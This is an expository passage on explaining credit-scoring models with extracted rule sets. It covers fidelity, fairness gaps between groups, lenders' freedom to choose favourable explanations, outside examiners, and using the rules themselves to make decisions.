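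Even a good rule set can disagree with the network about many people. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants and its extracted rules have a fidelity of 95 per cent. The rules predict a different outcome from the network's for 500 applicants, and these disagreements may be concentrated among the people refused. If the network refuses 2,000 people and the rules would have approved 300 of them, the rules contradict 15 per cent of the refusals, and refused applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

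The bank can find these cases by running the rules and the network side by side. The other 9,500 are harder, because the rules and the network may reach the same answer for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the data Rudin examined, so a rule that predicts an arrest because someone is black could match such a model's predictions fairly well. The rule would still be a false account of how the model makes them.

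Rudin thinks something like this happened to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the simple model made COMPAS look worse than it was. A lender could also benefit from an error that made its system look better.

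Rudin proposes using a model that people can understand from the start. On data with meaningful features, such as credit records, she finds that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones. For predicting arrests in one Florida county, a list of three rules did as well as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Anyone can see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and can argue about whether it should.

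The short list is also easier to apply without mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 entries is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

For a form with only age, sex and number of offences, it is about 3 per cent.

Rudin suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Even this would be useful, because it would force lenders to run a comparison they might otherwise skip. Earlier tests on public data suggest that a network would often have no advantage.

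The full rule set for Lal and Mithal's income network had perfect fidelity, yet nobody would call that network interpretable. This is a counterexample to Rudin's argument that explanations "cannot have perfect fidelity" because a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, which would then have been interpretable all along. Rudin's objection still holds for rule sets short enough to read. Longer rule sets can avoid it, but only by becoming so long that people have to query them.

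Rudin also accepts that explanations can help developers find faults. In one case, a network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the equipment type. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed this. An explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time can still point to a problem if someone then checks it against the network. It is much less suitable as the final account of why a lender refused a particular person a loan.

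### Fidelity for different groups

An average fidelity score also does not show who receives the wrong explanations. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured the fidelity of several post-hoc methods separately for different groups of people. On four widely used data sets, it found that fidelity differed between groups by up to 7 per cent, partly because explanations can draw on group membership through other features.

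An average shows little of this. Suppose 9,000 of the bank's 10,000 applicants belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority, and the gap is 7 percentage points.

| Group | Applicants | Fidelity (%) | Applicants for whom the rules predict the wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 95.7 | 387 |
| Minority | 1,000 | 88.7 | 113 |
| All | 10,000 | 95.0 | 500 |

A member of the minority is more than twice as likely to get an explanation that doesn't match the decision, even though the bank truthfully reports a fidelity of 95 per cent. In the worst case, all 500 errors would affect the minority. Fidelity for that group would then be 50 per cent, no better than chance, while overall fidelity would still be 95 per cent.

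*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) examines when such gaps arise, using three data sets and six explanation methods. The gaps were more likely with some methods, including SHAP, and when the model being explained was complex and non-linear, like most networks that anyone would want to extract rules from. The study also covers properties other than fidelity, such as the stability of explanations.

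Neither paper is specifically about rule extraction, so the size of the gaps may differ for extracted rules, but the cause is plausibly the same. A method that limits the number of rules gains most by describing large groups well. The order in which Trepan grows its tree and the pruning of unused rules both favour common cases. If a minority's applications differ from the majority's, the rules that describe the minority's applications are the most likely to be dropped.

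### When the explainer and the applicant have opposed interests

The errors discussed so far have been accidental. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) also considers who supplies the explanation. In what it calls a cooperative context, everyone wants the explanation to be informative, as when developers look for faults in their own model or, to a degree, when a company explains its diagnostic software to the doctors who use it. In an adversarial context, the parties want different things. An applicant refused by a bank wants grounds to challenge the decision, while the bank, which supplies the explanation, would prefer that nobody could challenge it.

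The interests of whoever explains a decision would matter less if there were only one correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. To assess whether an applicant's income or postcode mattered more, one method measures how the output responds to small changes in the applicant's data. Another compares the applicant with a reference group, and a third looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Each is a defensible way of assigning importance, but they can give different answers.

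Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction for one person. The model predicts income from twelve features. SHAP gave a large role to the first feature, while DiCE identified the ninth as the most important. A bank that chooses the method therefore has some choice over the reasons it gives, without stating anything false.

The two DiCE suggestions in State's study show the same freedom on a small scale. Both were true of the model, but a bank could look sensible by sending only the one about a guarantor. The customer would then not learn that having extra dependants could also have helped.

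Bordt and colleagues point out that people come to trust an expert's explanations by testing them repeatedly, and that an expert who expects to be tested has a reason to be honest. Most loan applicants deal with a lender's model only once, so they have no other decision or explanation to compare theirs with.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for the law's purposes in adversarial contexts. They argue that when people can test an explanation properly, it is usually better to test the decisions directly. And if society is unwilling to leave the deployer of an opaque model any discretion, the only solution is to forbid the model and require an interpretable one or some other constrained method.

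A rule set for a whole network limits the bank's choice of reasons. The bank can't give one applicant a reason based on income and a similar applicant a reason based on postcode unless the rules distinguish them, and two applicants who compared letters could notice if it did. But the bank still chooses which rule set to publish. As the chest X-ray trees showed, rule sets that give different reasons can match a network almost equally well, and a rule set with high fidelity can make an unfair model look fair.

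*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a study by Lünich and Keller in which students considered simplified decision trees fairer than explanations of a complex model, even though the underlying decisions were equally biased. If simplicity alone makes a system seem fair, a short rule set will tend to reassure people whether or not the system is fair.

### Reporting fidelity for each decision

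One reply to these objections is that the bank can check each applicant instead of relying on an average. Before it sends an explanation, it can run both the rules and the network on that applicant. If they disagree, the rules do not explain the decision, and the bank can pass the case to a person. This handles the 500 applicants in the example with almost no extra effort.

The bank can also report the fidelity of each rule. Suppose "IF past default THEN decline" covers 1,000 applicants and the network declines 990 of them, while another rule for declining covers 40 applicants and the network declines 26. The first rule has a fidelity of 99 per cent and the second 65 per cent. An applicant given the second rule as a reason should know that the network approves about a third of the people that rule covers.

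Neither check shows that the network used the reason in the rule. Testing that requires changing the inputs. If the network refuses people because of past defaults, adding a default to the records of approved applicants should turn nearly all of the approvals into refusals. If it relies on postcodes instead, most of those applicants will still be approved. This test is stronger than comparing outcomes for real applicants because it separates two features that usually occur together. But separating them can also produce unusual records, such as a default in an otherwise spotless history, and the network's decision on such a record may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary cases.

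If a program can prove that the network refuses everyone with a past default, then an applicant's default was enough for the refusal, whatever else was in the application. But an applicant may meet the conditions for refusal under two proven rules, perhaps one about a default and one about income. The bank would have to report every rule that applies, because an applicant told of only one would discover the other after fixing the first.

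Fidelity is easy to calculate for separate groups, but the figure is less reliable when a group is small. If the rules match the network for 45 out of 50 people, the measured fidelity is 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 78 and 97 per cent. A bank with few minority applicants could therefore miss a gap of the size found in the 2022 study, or report one that doesn't exist. Adding artificial inputs would help only if they resembled that group's real applications.

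All these figures come from the bank, so they answer Rudin better than they answer Bordt and colleagues.

### Extraction by outsiders

The more direct reply to Bordt and colleagues is to take the choice of explanation away from the bank. Pedagogical methods don't require access to the network's weights, so a regulator or court-appointed expert could extract the rules and choose the method, the inputs and the size of the rule set. One expert in State's interviews similarly suggested oversight by an independent body.

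An outside examiner also changes the bank's incentives. A regulator sees thousands of the same bank's decisions year after year, so it can test the bank's explanations repeatedly, which a single applicant cannot do. This gives the bank a reason to avoid explanations that would keep failing the regulator's checks.

For this arrangement to work, the examiner must be able to run many inputs through the model the bank actually uses. The examiner should confirm that it is the same model by comparing its outputs with the bank's records of past decisions. The examiner also needs realistic applications, which in practice means confidential data that applicants and consumer groups will rarely have.

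Even an honest examiner may find that several rule sets fit the network equally well, and will then have to pick one or report them all. But an honest examiner has no reason to prefer the one that makes the network look best.

Bordt and colleagues would ask why the examiner needs rules. With that much access, the examiner can test the decisions directly by comparing approval rates between groups or changing one feature at a time. This objection is right when the examiner already has a question in mind. Rules are more useful for suggesting questions, as the collarbone did in the chest X-ray study. The evidence against the bank would then be the network's decisions, not the rule.

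### Letting the rules decide

The third reply is to make the explanation and the model the same thing. The bank extracts a rule set, tests it, then retires the network and uses the rules to make decisions. Fidelity is no longer an issue, because the rules no longer have to match the network. When an applicant asks why the bank refused, the rule that applied is the exact reason, and a regulator can inspect the decision system directly by reading the rules.

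This is compatible with Rudin's position if the rule set is short, because the bank then ends up with an interpretable model. The bank has used the network only to find the rules, and it should check whether rules trained directly on the data would have done as well.

The loss in accuracy has a limit. If the network is right about 80 per cent of applicants and the rules agree with it on 95 per cent, the rules are right about at least 75 per cent and at most 85. For a bank with 10,000 applicants, the worst case is 500 more wrong decisions. The credit-scoring results for support vector machines suggest that the actual loss is usually small. A bank may still reject the rules, because small differences in accuracy are worth a lot of money across a large loan book. By rejecting them on these grounds, the bank would at least put a figure on what it gains from keeping the network.

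The form of the rules matters more once they are used to make the decisions. A refused applicant needs a rule that explains the refusal, which the four-branch loan tree provides but the two approval rules do not. In an ordered list, such as Rudin's example about arrests, the rule that applies may be only part of the explanation. Someone reaches the third rule partly because the first two did not apply, so a full explanation must include all three.

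A rule set that makes decisions doesn't have to be short enough to read in full. Rudin notes that a logical model can be large even if each explanation it gives is small. A tree with ten thousand branches sends each applicant down one of them, and the bank can print that branch in a letter. No one could check the whole tree by hand for unfair conditions, but a program could find every branch that mentions marital status. Jacobsson's idea of querying a rule set instead of reading it is strongest here, because the rules themselves make the decisions, so the answers don't depend on how well the rules match a network.

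Exact rules can still be unfair because they may carry over a proxy the network learned, such as a postcode. They also don't provide the justification that the legal experts requested. The rule denies loans to people with a past default, but somebody at the bank still has to defend that policy.

A bank has a better chance of correcting mistakes when the extracted rules themselves make the decisions. If a reviewer agrees that it is unreasonable to count a default from fifteen years ago, the bank can change the rule for future applicants, search its records for everyone the old rule refused, and reopen those cases. If a separate network made the decisions, the bank would have to retrain it, confirm that the change had worked, and extract the rules again before it could tell anyone what the new policy was.
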